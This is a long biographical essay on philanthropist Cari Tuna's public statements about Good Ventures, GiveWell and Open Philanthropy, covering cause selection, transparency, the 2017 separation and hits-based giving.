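# Cari Tuna's public statements on Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, 2012 to 2024

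## First statements as a new donor, 2010 to 2013

Cari Tuna is an American philanthropist and former newspaper reporter. She and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, created the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. In *Our Story*, a letter on the foundation's website, they say they have given more than $5 billion so far, for causes including malaria, lead poisoning, pandemics and "increasingly powerful AI systems". Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving, which advises the foundation on its grants and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

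Tuna grew up in Evansville, Indiana, the eldest of three children of two doctors, and studied political science at Yale. She was a new reporter in the Wall Street Journal's San Francisco bureau when a co-worker set her up on a blind date with Moskovitz in 2009, according to a Washington Post profile by Ariana Eunjung Cha (2014), *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*. Moskovitz had recently left Facebook to start Asana, which makes software for coordinating work. Because Asana took up his time, working out how to give the money away fell mostly to her. She left journalism in 2011 according to Cha, but in 2010 according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025).

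The couple's first public commitment was the Giving Pledge, a campaign by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett that asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. They joined in December 2010, in a group of seventeen families. Their letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), is written in Moskovitz's voice and thanks "a partner in Cari" for sharing his priorities. He promised that the two of them would spend the next few years identifying causes and give "with both urgency and mindfulness". Six months later, Fortune's *Charity on a grand scale* (2011) still introduced Tuna through his description of her as his "partner" in philanthropy. By then she was president of Good Ventures, which the couple had founded in May 2011.

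### First public texts

Tuna's first statement on record in her own words appeared on 23 December 2011 on the blog of GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, she announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports treatment for parasitic worms. These were GiveWell's first and second choices that year. Six other charities on its "standout" list would get money in the following months.

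Tuna had learned of GiveWell about a year earlier from *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's book on the duty to give. Around the same time, a mutual friend introduced her to Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders. Moskovitz and Tuna now describe an early conversation with him as a turning point. Karnofsky told them that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent by adding iodine to salt, and they wondered how many other problems were like that. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, so she was a board member when she praised its rigour that December. The blog disclosed this in its first line.

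In the post, Tuna wrote that Good Ventures' priorities were to learn how to do as much good as possible and to become a resource for other donors. She hoped the work would contribute over time to lasting reductions in poverty. She also said that one idea had changed how she thought about giving: donors should be at least as thoughtful about philanthropic investments as about financial ones.

A reader, Eric Friedman, asked in the comments which other sources of research she rated and whether she gave to groups outside GiveWell's list. Tuna replied in January 2012. She named academic centres and books, including *Poor Economics* by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, but said GiveWell differed from most other resources because it would "make a judgement call" instead of leaving donors to find their own way. She had also learned a great deal from other foundations, though she said most of what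 they knew never reached individual donors. Good Ventures would fund groups that GiveWell had not recommended, she wrote, choosing grants for "wide exposure" to different fields and ways of working, but it was just getting started and had few insights to share. Caroline Preston of the Chronicle of Philanthropy, however, advised nonprofits that wanted some of the Facebook fortune to get onto GiveWell's list, in an article excerpted in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Another Facebook Co-Founder Gets Philanthropic* (2012).

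Good Ventures opened its own blog on 25 June 2012, three days before GiveWell announced that the two organisations would work closely together. In *Our Vision, Mission & Initial Approach to Giving*, Tuna gave the mission as "to help humanity thrive" and called it purposefully broad, because both the problems and the tools for solving them would change. She wrote that she and Moskovitz had strong values but "few preconceived notions about how to do the most good", and she counted this "blank slate" as an asset. Unlike most philanthropists, who commit to causes at the outset, the couple would spend a long time deciding. She used the phrase "blank slate" again in 2014, when she told Cha that she lacked the fixed worldview donors tend to bring from successful careers elsewhere.

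The same post listed three approaches to guide the first grants: cost-effective ways of improving quality of life worldwide, public policies that "protect or expand personal freedom", and greater effectiveness and transparency among charities and funders. The first and third are close to GiveWell's programme. The second reflects a political value the couple already held, and Good Ventures was acting on it that month with grants for drug policy reform and same-sex marriage.

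### "Key Questions for Every New Donor"

Tuna set out her early thinking most fully in *Key Questions for Every New Donor*, a short Good Ventures text dated 12 March 2013. In it, she answered five questions that she thought every donor faces, knowingly or not.

Tuna wrote that people give for family, faith, a favourite cause or the pleasure of it, and that Good Ventures gave to improve the lives "of as many people as possible as much as possible". She added, "We believe that all lives are valuable, including future lives." She said such principles had big implications for grantmaking, but did not otherwise explain the phrase "including future lives". A donor who counts people not yet born has a reason to care about dangers that could cut the future short. Tuna publicly accepted that future lives count at a time when her foundation's largest grants went to fighting malaria.

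Tuna planned to start giving right away, but on a small scale, and to give dramatically more once the foundation was confident it could find outstanding opportunities. She expected the money to do the most good within the couple's lifetimes, especially in the coming decades, which she thought would bring society "great opportunity and risk".

Good Ventures had not yet chosen its causes. It was looking across direct aid, research and development, and policy advocacy for areas where it could have an outsized effect.

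Tuna was willing to fund work in any region and thought this openness was a comparative advantage. Much of the money had gone to the poorest places, where a dollar goes further, but she was also funding groups in rich countries that might raise well-being on a large scale.

Tuna said Good Ventures would give publicly because anonymity would limit its impact. She said that talking about its successes and shortcomings would help other donors give better, and might prompt some people to start giving.

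She argued for the second answer at most length. Her first reason for not waiting was that giving is the best way to learn how to give. Her second was that good done today compounds, since people with more power over their lives are better placed to help themselves and others. Her third was that economic growth, new technology and smarter giving could leave fewer good opportunities in future, so that saving a life might cost much more in 20 years, which she noted "would be a great development". She credited GiveWell with this last idea, and all three are in GiveWell's *Give now or give later?*, which Karnofsky had published in December 2011. Karnofsky was less sure. He saw no clear answer and settled on giving a fixed share of his income every year.

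The obvious case for waiting is that invested money grows. Karnofsky guessed that empowering people has a higher "interest rate" than saving does. *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later* illustrates the comparison with a 5 percent return on investments and a gift whose benefits grow by 20 percent in the first year, then more slowly each year until they match economic growth of 3 percent. On those figures, the investor needs about 40 years to catch up, not counting the benefits of the gift the investor eventually makes. That larger gift can also grow quickly at first, and if it is made in year 28 and its growth is included, waiting does considerably more good. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in *If More Now, Less Later*, where he argued that if needs are as strong in the future as they are today, any positive interest rate is enough to justify saving.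 Tuna's second reason, the compounding argument, is therefore weak without her third, that opportunities will get worse.

Whether they will is uncertain, and there was a serious argument the other way. Paul Christiano, in *The best reason to give later* (2013), pointed out that researchers had rigorously assessed only a tiny fraction of charitable opportunities, so the best ones known in a few years would probably beat the best ones known now. He granted Tuna's point about learning, since most of the learning would stop if everyone stopped giving. But he thought that only a small part of giving teaches anybody much, and that buying more bednets was a poor way to learn. Karnofsky had shifted toward giving later by December 2013, when he wrote in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (2013) that he tended to expect better opportunities in future, even after accounting for the downsides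 of delay.

Good Ventures' giving fits the first reason far better than the other two. If good deeds compound faster than investments and opportunities are getting worse, a donor should spend heavily at once. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said that by this logic donors should borrow to give, and Karnofsky replied that learning was the reason to spread gifts out. According to Cha, the foundation had made 61 grants worth nearly $45 million by the end of 2014, about half of one percent of Moskovitz's fortune, which Forbes put at $8.1 billion. Tuna argued for giving now, but she gave a little to learn and kept nearly everything for later. Apart from the bednets, this is roughly what Christiano recommended.

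### Giving in order to learn

Tuna called some of these early gifts learning grants. In Good Ventures' *Learning Grants in Policy Advocacy* (February 2013), she defined them as grants made after "basic but not extensive due diligence" to organisations working on promising causes, in the hope of learning more afterwards. She argued that the most valuable knowledge in a field is often informal, and that people share it more readily with a supporter than with a stranger. Staff at other large foundations had given her the same advice.

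Her examples came from policy advocacy. She thought it was riskier and harder to judge than bednets, but potentially among the most powerful uses of charitable money because governments spend so much. In June 2012 Good Ventures gave $150,000 to the Drug Policy Alliance, which works to reduce the harms of both drug use and drug prohibition. Tuna had the impression that it was the leading group in its field, and after making the grant she hired consultants to check. Also in June, Good Ventures gave $150,000 to Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States. Another $100,000 went through a community foundation to Freedom to Marry's political arm for advertisements in Maine, where voters approved same-sex marriage that November.

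Tuna said openly that she had picked these causes because they interested her, the November ballots offered a timely chance to learn, and she already knew people in both fields. Sean Eldridge, who advised Freedom to Marry and whose husband had co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, recommended the group. This was far from a systematic comparison of causes, but the sums were small and she did not claim it was one. Good Ventures' *Drug Policy Alliance* grant page lists renewals in 2013 and 2014, with learning still a stated purpose.

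Good Ventures also tried to learn by putting money into a bigger funder's project and watching its progress. Its *Co-Funding with the Gates Foundation* (August 2012) describes how Tuna's team asked the Gates Foundation about malaria, tuberculosis and nutrition, and the foundation's staff suggested ten projects. Tuna chose one in Myanmar, where malaria parasites were becoming resistant to the drug artemisinin. Pills containing artemisinin alone encourage resistance, and the project aimed to replace them in private shops with pills that combine it with a second drug. Other funders had committed about $27.5 million of the estimated $35 million cost, and Good Ventures contributed $1 million. The project seemed the most likely of the ten to produce data on its own results, and the Gates malaria team had said it might have to shrink without more money.

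That last point did not hold up well. In April 2013 Good Ventures' *An update on our grant to Population Services International Myanmar* reported slower progress than planned, partly because an agreement with the government was delayed. More awkwardly, it also reported that nobody could forecast the project's finances precisely enough to tell whether it had needed the extra funds. The grant therefore didn't show whether $1 million made a difference, but it was probably a useful lesson in how little a co-funder can rely on a larger partner's word about a funding gap. Tuna's readers could see this because the foundation published the update.

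### The promise of openness and the retreat from it

In Good Ventures' *Notes from Key Conversations*, published in August 2012, Tuna set a goal of sharing "as much as possible" about what the foundation was learning and funding. Her stated hypothesis was that many donors would make better decisions if they could see honest, detailed information about other donors' giving and charities' results. The foundation had begun posting notes of its meetings with charities, academics and other funders, with more than 20 so far. Everyone interviewed could edit the notes or keep them private.

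That consent rule came out of bad experiences. GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* describes people who felt "ambushed" when its staff asked to publish notes after a frank talk, so the two organisations drafted a standard request to send beforehand. The published notes could be quite detailed. In Open Philanthropy's *Meeting on May 16, 2012* (2012), Tuna opens by asking the leaders of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic arm of another technology fortune, how they decide which groups to support and which to turn down.

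In November 2013 an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy presented the couple as recruits to effective altruism, the movement for using evidence and reason to do the most good. Tuna told the Chronicle that foundations hold some of the best information about charities and often fail to share it, but she declined to say how much money Good Ventures had. She said there were good reasons for confidentiality, but "directionally speaking, we want to challenge ourselves to be more open".

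Open Philanthropy later published less about its grants, and Tuna's colleagues explained why. In September 2014 Karnofsky wrote in a post on Open Philanthropy's blog that he no longer found it mysterious that foundations publish so little. He explained that writing about a grant meant writing about the organisation that received it, and agreeing on the wording could take months. He still thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the drawbacks, but two years later he had changed his mind, at least about full explanations of every grant. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about each grant and was using the word "transparency" less because it suggested completeness.

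Karnofsky gave several reasons for publishing less. The case for a grant now often rested on long conversations with experts, which a public page could not reproduce. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. General readers offered few useful criticisms. In contested areas, publishing could tip off a grantee's opponents, invite harassment or lead to damaging misreadings. Programme staff also no longer wrote the public versions, so each one meant extra work for somebody else. These are reasonable grounds for publishing less, but they have little to do with Tuna's 2012 hypothesis about whether other donors would choose better, and Karnofsky offered no evidence on that either way.

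The organisation retreated further from transparency when it changed its name. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that it used to publish notes from nearly every expert conversation, but that "radical transparency didn't scale well". Openness remained one of its values but was no longer "the centerpiece of our identity". The new website replaced the single shared grants database with a selection of featured grants for each fund.

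## The GiveWell partnership and the search for causes, 2012 to 2017

In June 2012 Good Ventures and GiveWell announced that they would look for giving opportunities together. In Good Ventures' short announcement, *Teaming Up With GiveWell*, Tuna wrote that the two remained separate legal entities with separate boards, and that each kept full authority over its own funds and could pursue projects outside their shared interests. She thought working as a team was the fastest way to make progress where those interests overlapped. She left the details to Karnofsky, who explained them on GiveWell's blog.

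Where their work overlapped, the two organisations kept one priority list and divided tasks by consensus to avoid duplication. If a charity brought Tuna an idea in an area that GiveWell was handling, she would pass it to GiveWell instead of assessing it herself. The two teams would share confidential material when its owners agreed, and they might interview the same job candidates. If they could not settle a disagreement, each would decide how to use its own resources, though Karnofsky said this had not happened yet. GiveWell was also planning to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to be near Tuna's team.

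Karnofsky found the arrangement unusual and wondered why others had not tried it. One possible reason, he wrote, was that it "isn't a good idea" and its problems would show up later, so he had spelled out what would happen in a disagreement. He was more inclined to suspect that charities rarely work this way because they copy the habits of companies. Charities with the same mission have no profits to divide, so they can work as a team without a single boss.

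A reader suggested that GiveWell and Good Ventures might evaluate opportunities independently and compare results instead of dividing the work. The reader said that economists preparing evidence for lawsuits have every analysis done twice, by different people, and make far fewer mistakes. Karnofsky replied that a single organisation could set up teams to check each other, and that GiveWell would do more of this if it had the staff.

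### Independence from a donor on the board

Tuna had been on GiveWell's board for over a year by then. Good Ventures was the largest funder GiveWell worked with and had covered about 10 percent of GiveWell's operating budget in 2011. Before a board meeting on 9 August 2012, GiveWell's staff wrote a paper on how close the two organisations should become. They listed three options: a full merger (which neither side had proposed), close coordination between separate organisations, and formal limits such as separate offices and a cap on Good Ventures' support.

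The staff saw large benefits in staying close. Good Ventures could get meetings with foundations and scholars more easily than GiveWell, while GiveWell had more employees and experience. But they warned that a closer relationship would make it harder for GiveWell to keep "substantive and perceived control" of its research, which mattered for its credibility with ordinary donors. They also noted that losing one relationship could sharply cut the money from major funders. As safeguards, they proposed that GiveWell disclose Good Ventures' role in every investigation and criticise Good Ventures publicly when it deserved it.

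After the meeting, GiveWell answered publicly in Open Philanthropy's *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell's Evolution* and released the audio of the discussion. It said it would keep working closely with Good Ventures but would not become a consultant to that foundation or tailor its research to any major donor. It promised written guidelines to protect its independence and asked readers to report any concerns.

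For GiveWell, then, independence meant deciding for itself what to study and recommend, while still working closely with Good Ventures. Under a policy last updated in May 2016, Good Ventures held the office lease and donated GiveWell's share of the space (GiveWell, 2016). Staff of one organisation could represent the other in meetings if authorised, and the two exchanged confidential information fairly freely. Separate boards and budgets offer protection if the partners fall out, but they are less useful for detecting influence when the partners agree on nearly everything, because an outsider can't tell whether GiveWell reached a view alone or moved towards its funder's.

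Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a critical series of blog posts, argued that GiveWell and Good Ventures should separate their decisions much further. He objected that GiveWell considered the foundation's institutional interests when making recommendations to it, which he called "a massive conflict of interest". He thought that such advice should come from somewhere else and that GiveWell should recommend the best charities it could find. GiveWell did adopt one of the limits its staff had listed in 2012. According to GiveWell (2017), a statement it still updates, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving may not fund more than 20 percent of its operating expenses. The cap makes GiveWell's budget less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but it does not cover the much larger sums they give to the charities GiveWell recommends.

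### From a long list to a few causes

The joint search grew out of GiveWell Labs, which GiveWell had started in 2011 to consider giving opportunities of any kind, including ones without the strong evidence it required of its top charities. In August 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* (2014) gave two meanings for "open". The team was open to many possible causes instead of starting with fixed ones, and it was open about its work, including its shortcomings. The new name also avoided tying the project to just one partner. The project was still only a brand, and its staff worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) called the new name a step towards possibly running GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project as separate organisations.

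Cha's profile in the Washington Post that December, based on Tuna's first major interview, describes how the team narrowed the possibilities. In 2011, Tuna had started listing causes in an online document as she thought of them, including malaria, microfinance, marijuana policy, the arts, and nuclear security. The list grew into a spreadsheet with hundreds of entries. Four full-time researchers, including Tuna and Karnofsky, divided up the topics and did "shallow" investigations, which meant calling a few experts and reading a few good papers.

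They then applied three tests. The first was importance, meaning how many people a problem affects and how badly. The second was tractability, meaning whether anyone could solve the problem in the short or long term. The third, which Open Philanthropy later called neglectedness, was how crowded the field was, since a new donor usually adds less where many capable people already work.

A cause that did well went on to an in-depth investigation, which could take months and include interviews with as many as 50 people. The aim was to find specific projects that might make a difference. The teaching case *Good Ventures* (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015), written for Stanford's business school, calls the process a "funnel" of shallow, medium and deep investigations and presents it as a model for other donors. Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen was not a detached observer, however, as Cha describes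 her as Tuna's friend and mentor.

After three years and several hundred interviews, the team had settled on four broad categories: US policy, global catastrophic risks, international aid and science. Criminal justice reform was one cause that rose within US policy. The United States imprisoned a larger share of its people than almost any other country and also had the highest homicide rate in the developed world, which suggested to Tuna's team that something was not working. In November 2014 she gathered about a dozen policy experts at a Washington hotel to discuss projects she might fund. She also argued that the politics of the moment made reform more tractable, telling Cha afterwards that both parties were increasingly interested in reducing imprisonment and that such openings were rare.

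### Why asteroids dropped off the list

Tuna wanted the list to include "anything that could seriously derail humanity's progress". Asteroids were an early candidate but were easy to rule out. Cha put the odds of an impact on the scale of the one that killed off the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and the odds of a smaller one that could still cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000. Cha did not say what period these odds covered.

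The odds are chances per year. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, used the same figures and said they came from the US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), which lists them as average gaps between impacts: about 700,000 years for an asteroid one kilometre across and 100 million years for one ten kilometres across. GiveWell's original investigation does not contain the odds. GiveWell (2013) instead measured the danger in expected deaths per year, averaged over a very long time, and cited an estimate of 91.

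A yearly chance of 1 in 700,000 comes to about 1 in 7,000 over a century, which is the background risk if we know nothing about where the asteroids are. By 2011, NASA had found about 93 percent of the asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of them was going to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk came from the other 7 percent. Seven percent of 1 in 7,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is Berger's figure for the remaining risk of a global catastrophe in the coming century. NASA believed it had found every asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs.

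The team concluded that asteroid defense was too crowded a cause: "Basically, NASA has this covered." The problem was tractable, since astronomers know how to find asteroids and engineers have designed several ways to deflect them. The potential harm was enormous, but other people's work had already removed most of the risk.

Berger ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks he would fund, even though the US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, while NASA's asteroid search received only about $20 million. The search needed $50 million a year to find 90 percent of asteroids over 140 metres across by 2030. Biosecurity covers pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research. Many of the people Berger had spoken to thought the country was badly prepared, and foundations were giving very little. He also thought a private donor might influence how the government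 used its much larger budget.

More money for asteroid searches would have achieved little. Alan Harris, a scientist whose work GiveWell cited, estimated that another 16 years of searching, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars, would reduce expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. So "crowded" is best read as a judgement about how much useful work remains, which a donor can't determine from a budget.

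Large volcanic eruptions failed on tractability instead, because scientists could not reliably predict them and nobody could prevent them. Berger put the chance of one big enough to cause major crop failures at below 1 percent per century, perhaps well below, but eruptions could still be a far greater danger than asteroids. Biosecurity, research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and possibly AI looked more promising to him.

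Cha wrote that the couple wanted to evaluate every cause systematically on its merits, but Berger described the work on catastrophic risks as "far from comprehensive". The team had often picked a topic because it suspected other donors were neglecting it, or because somebody in its network had suggested it. Most of the people Berger found who compared such risks with one another had links to effective altruism, as did GiveWell. The rankings could still be right, but causes that nobody in those circles supported were less likely to be considered.

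### The argument against following one's passion

People in Silicon Valley mostly told Tuna to choose a cause she believed in or a problem that had affected her personally. They pointed to Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, and to the $150 million that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given for research on Parkinson's disease, for which he carries a risk gene. Tuna told Cha that following a passion can be a great way to give, but that a donor who goes by passion alone leaves "a lot of opportunity for impact on the table".

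Tuna's example was iodine deficiency, an easily prevented problem that Karnofsky had described to her early on and that she called "not a super-sexy topic". Few rich Americans are likely to know a child it has harmed. Donors who give to what has moved them personally will tend to miss problems that mainly affect people unlike themselves, even when those problems are cheap to solve. Tuna made this point more directly in a 2025 interview published by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. She called giving by passion a valid approach, but said that if every major donor gave that way, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities, "especially the most disadvantaged people".

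This is a good argument about donors as a group, but it is weaker as advice to any one donor, because passion has practical uses. A donor who loves a cause may stay with it through years of slow progress, learn the field thoroughly and persuade friends to join in, while one who chose it from a spreadsheet may leave when another cause looks better. Cha quotes Matt Cohler, a venture capitalist who had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, on how hard it is to stay focused when people constantly ask for help.

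Tuna's own giving does not settle the question. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that her heart had been in global health and development for most of her time in philanthropy. Good Ventures has funded that work since 2011, and its persistence could reflect the strength of the case, her attachment to it, or both. For causes she felt less strongly about, she came to rely on specialist staff. That may be the better answer to the objection, since an organisation can hire people who are devoted to a field even when its donor has little enthusiasm for it.

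A deeper objection is that research cannot rank very different causes without value judgements. Berger acknowledged this in his discussion of catastrophic risks. Most natural ones cause few deaths in an average year, so their apparent importance depends heavily on how much moral weight a donor gives to future generations. Tuna told Cha, as she had told other donors in 2013, that future people count. But she did not say how much, and experts on asteroids or prisons could not settle that question. The team avoided part of the problem by looking for causes within each of its four categories, so it compared asteroids mainly with other catastrophes and seldom directly with malaria.

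In March 2025 Tuna returned to these questions at the *Philanthropy Innovation Summit 2025*, a private event for donors run by Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS). She spoke with Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist and former member of GiveWell's board. Stanford PACS's recap, *2025 Philanthropy Innovation Summit*, reports that she defended the three tests and said the point was to do "the most good you can". It also reports that she acknowledged that metrics are useful but that some of the most meaningful impact is hard to measure. Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing* page also lists the limits of quantifying impact among the subjects she discussed.

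In the Associated Press interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried that November, she said "there isn't one right answer" about how to do the most good, though she still thought donors should grapple with the question. In the 2026 interview she added that the three tests have to be weighed together, since people may neglect a problem because it is so hard to solve. With these remarks she concedes much of the objection about values. Her remaining case is more modest and, on the whole, convincing. Someone who gives by passion also makes a value judgement, usually without comparing it with anything. The three tests at least make a donor look at the alternatives, and they can eliminate some causes, as they did with asteroids, without agreement on the deepest questions.

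### The separation of 2017

By 2016 most of the staff worked almost entirely on either GiveWell's charity recommendations or the Open Philanthropy Project. The project became an independent organisation on 1 June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had first met that year. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, while Open Philanthropy was comfortable with debatable judgement calls. Open Philanthropy's link to GiveWell had led some grantees to misunderstand what it wanted, and Karnofsky did not want its more controversial work to damage GiveWell's reputation.

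The doubt Karnofsky had raised in 2012 proved only partly right. The split happened because two teams inside GiveWell used different methods. Karnofsky reported no falling-out with Good Ventures, and he expected Tuna and Moskovitz to remain among GiveWell's largest supporters.

Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company. This meant giving up a tax deduction on its running costs, but it could now recommend investments in companies and political contributions. Karnofsky gave the example of supporting candidates for district attorney who favoured criminal justice reform. The company would not have to file the public tax forms that nonprofits do, although the foundations making the grants still would.

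Tuna had a conflict of interest in the sale because she was a board member of the seller and an expected funder of the buyer. GiveWell left the decision to four directors without a conflict, including Reich. Tuna, Karnofsky and GiveWell's other founder, Elie Hassenfeld, took no part in the discussions or votes. GiveWell hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm. The new company paid $2.65 million for the project's assets, and fifteen employees moved to it. The two organisations continued to share an office, and Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld each sat on both boards.

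On 30 November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new funding that brought Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures' commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Of that, $2 billion is for malaria and will go to GiveWell, which will make the grants. Tuna remains on GiveWell's board.

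## Hits-based giving and Tuna's view of risk, 2014 to 2019

Tuna sometimes wondered if she was too careful with the money. "Dustin has more of a natural appetite for risk than I do," she told Cha in 2014. She said that feeling like a steward could make her "a little risk averse" and that she had to consciously work against that. A year earlier, Moskovitz had written on the question-and-answer site Quora that he and Tuna were "stewards of this capital" and that it "belongs to the world".

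Tuna seems to have meant that someone looking after other people's money may feel worse about wasting it than about wasting their own. But stewardship doesn't have to make a donor cautious, because a steward who avoids every gamble also lets the owners down if some of those gambles would have done far more good. Tuna told Cha that a poorly placed donation could have no impact "or even do harm", and that charities' marketing did not make the best choices obvious.

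A year later, Tuna told O'Neil (2015), in *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, that no cause was objectively the best, but that her team was trying to make "the best bets that we can make". O'Neil wrote that Open Philanthropy expected many "big swings and misses" in return for one or more home runs. Most of the money was not yet going to such bets. Good Ventures had given $77 million by then, about a third of it in a single grant to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households in Africa. Open Philanthropy's grants came to $15.4 million.

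### Karnofsky's case for hits

Karnofsky, not Tuna, wrote *Hits-based giving* (2016), the essay that set out this approach. He said that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing, as long as its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average result of making the same bet many times. Karnofsky considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths as promising as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

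A hypothetical example shows why a donor might prefer risky grants. Suppose one donor makes ten safe grants of $1 million each, and each grant helps 100 people, for a total of 1,000. Another donor makes ten risky grants of the same size. Nine achieve nothing, but the tenth helps 2,000 people, twice the first donor's total.

That advantage disappears if the donor misjudges the odds. If each risky grant has only a 1 in 20 chance of success, ten of them will help 1,000 people on average, no more than the safe ones. It also disappears if two of the nine failures each hurt 500 people as much as the success helps each person it reaches. *Hits-based giving* told donors to consider the worst plausible outcome. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, a later piece that discusses the risk-taking at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, puts more weight on this point and says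 that many risky actions turn out far worse than doing nothing.

Karnofsky expected risky grants to often have the higher expected value, because philanthropists can tolerate failure, but he did not favour risk for its own sake. A company has to make a profit and a government has to justify its spending to the public, while a foundation can support an unproven idea for decades. Venture capitalists also rely on a few big successes to pay for many failures.

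Karnofsky also drew on history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded farming research that led to the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession with no way of predicting whether it would work. Karnofsky chose these examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. They show that enormous successes happen, but not how often, and the argument for risky giving depends on that frequency.

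Much of the essay is about rules that Karnofsky considered sensible in other settings but wrong for finding hits. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing. It would also tolerate some conflicts of interest. Karnofsky used himself as an example. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and a ban on advice from friends would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

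He wrote that outsiders would often see poor decisions based on speculation and thin evidence, and that there was a real risk they would be right. His safeguards were to study a field deeply or trust someone who had, to seek out the best counterarguments, and to tell decision-makers about personal connections. He also ruled out deception and coercion because he believed that people sure of their unusual ideas had done great harm through such methods.

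In 2016 every grant recommendation needed approval from both Tuna and Karnofsky, though the long-term aim was to leave most decisions to the specialist who knew the cause best. By 2018 the organisation had a formula for delegating decisions, which Marc Gunther described in *Giving in the Light of Reason*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. For about half of their grants, by value, programme officers had to convince the board that the grant was a good idea. For another 40 percent, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger only had to see why the grant made sense. The last 10 percent got quick approval unless something looked alarming. Tuna thought she was too cautious, and the formula was a practical remedy because it allowed half the money to go to grants that had not fully persuaded her.

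### Tuna's talks and interviews

Tuna stopped explaining the strategy under her own name at about the time it became riskier. The last post credited to her in Good Ventures' blog index is dated 1 December 2014 and covers that year's grants to GiveWell's recommended charities. Karnofsky and other staff wrote most of the later posts on strategy, though the index names no author for some of them. Tuna presumably agreed with the main ideas, since she was approving the grants, but the arguments and wording are her colleagues'. Most of her own statements from these years come from interviews.

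On 7 August 2016, four months after Karnofsky's essay, William MacAskill interviewed Tuna at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher who helped to start the movement. EA Forum's *Cari Tuna* page gives the interview's title as "doing philanthropy better". Two years later, in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, MacAskill asked Karnofsky about Open Philanthropy's strategy and early successes.

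The press was interested in how Tuna chose causes. In Vox, *You have $8 billion* (Matthews, 2015) covered Open Philanthropy's interest in prisons, recessions and global catastrophes, and how hard it is to compare them. Tuna told Stephen Foley in a Financial Times video interview that she was looking for causes others had overlooked, according to Good Ventures' *Giving away a Facebook fortune*.

Discussing risk with the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018, Tuna said her team had studied the history of philanthropy and found that many of its "biggest claimed successes" came from improving policy or from breakthrough science. This is close to Karnofsky's historical argument, though the word "claimed" suggests that she did not take every success story at face value.

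Science became one of Open Philanthropy's main areas for risky bets. Between 2016 and 2018 it made nearly 20 science grants worth about $56 million in total. The largest, $17.5 million, went to Target Malaria, which is developing genetically modified mosquitoes to fight the disease. Another $11.4 million went to the biochemist David Baker and his collaborators, who design proteins that do not exist in nature and hoped to use them in a universal flu vaccine. The US National Institutes of Health had rejected Baker's vaccine proposal as too early and therefore too risky. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from other scientists whom the agency had rejected in a competition meant for high-risk ideas. About 120 applied, and four teams received $10.8 million in total.

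Tuna discussed the same programme in a September 2019 interview with the magazine Penta, *Open Philanthropy project's Cari Tuna on funding global health* (Schultz, 2019). The interview was about basic research that could eventually improve health on a large scale, including research on flu vaccines and on mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads quickly because nearly all their offspring inherit it.

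### Proven charities alongside risky bets

In August 2017 the Good Ventures blog published a post on taking risks and learning from failure. A post the following month explained why the foundation supported such different kinds of work. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* argues that some comparisons between causes depend on questions that evidence cannot easily settle. For example, if a chicken matters even 1 percent as much as a human, farm animal welfare looks like an outstanding cause, because farms treat billions of chickens cruelly every year. A donor who thinks chickens don't matter would do better to buy bednets.

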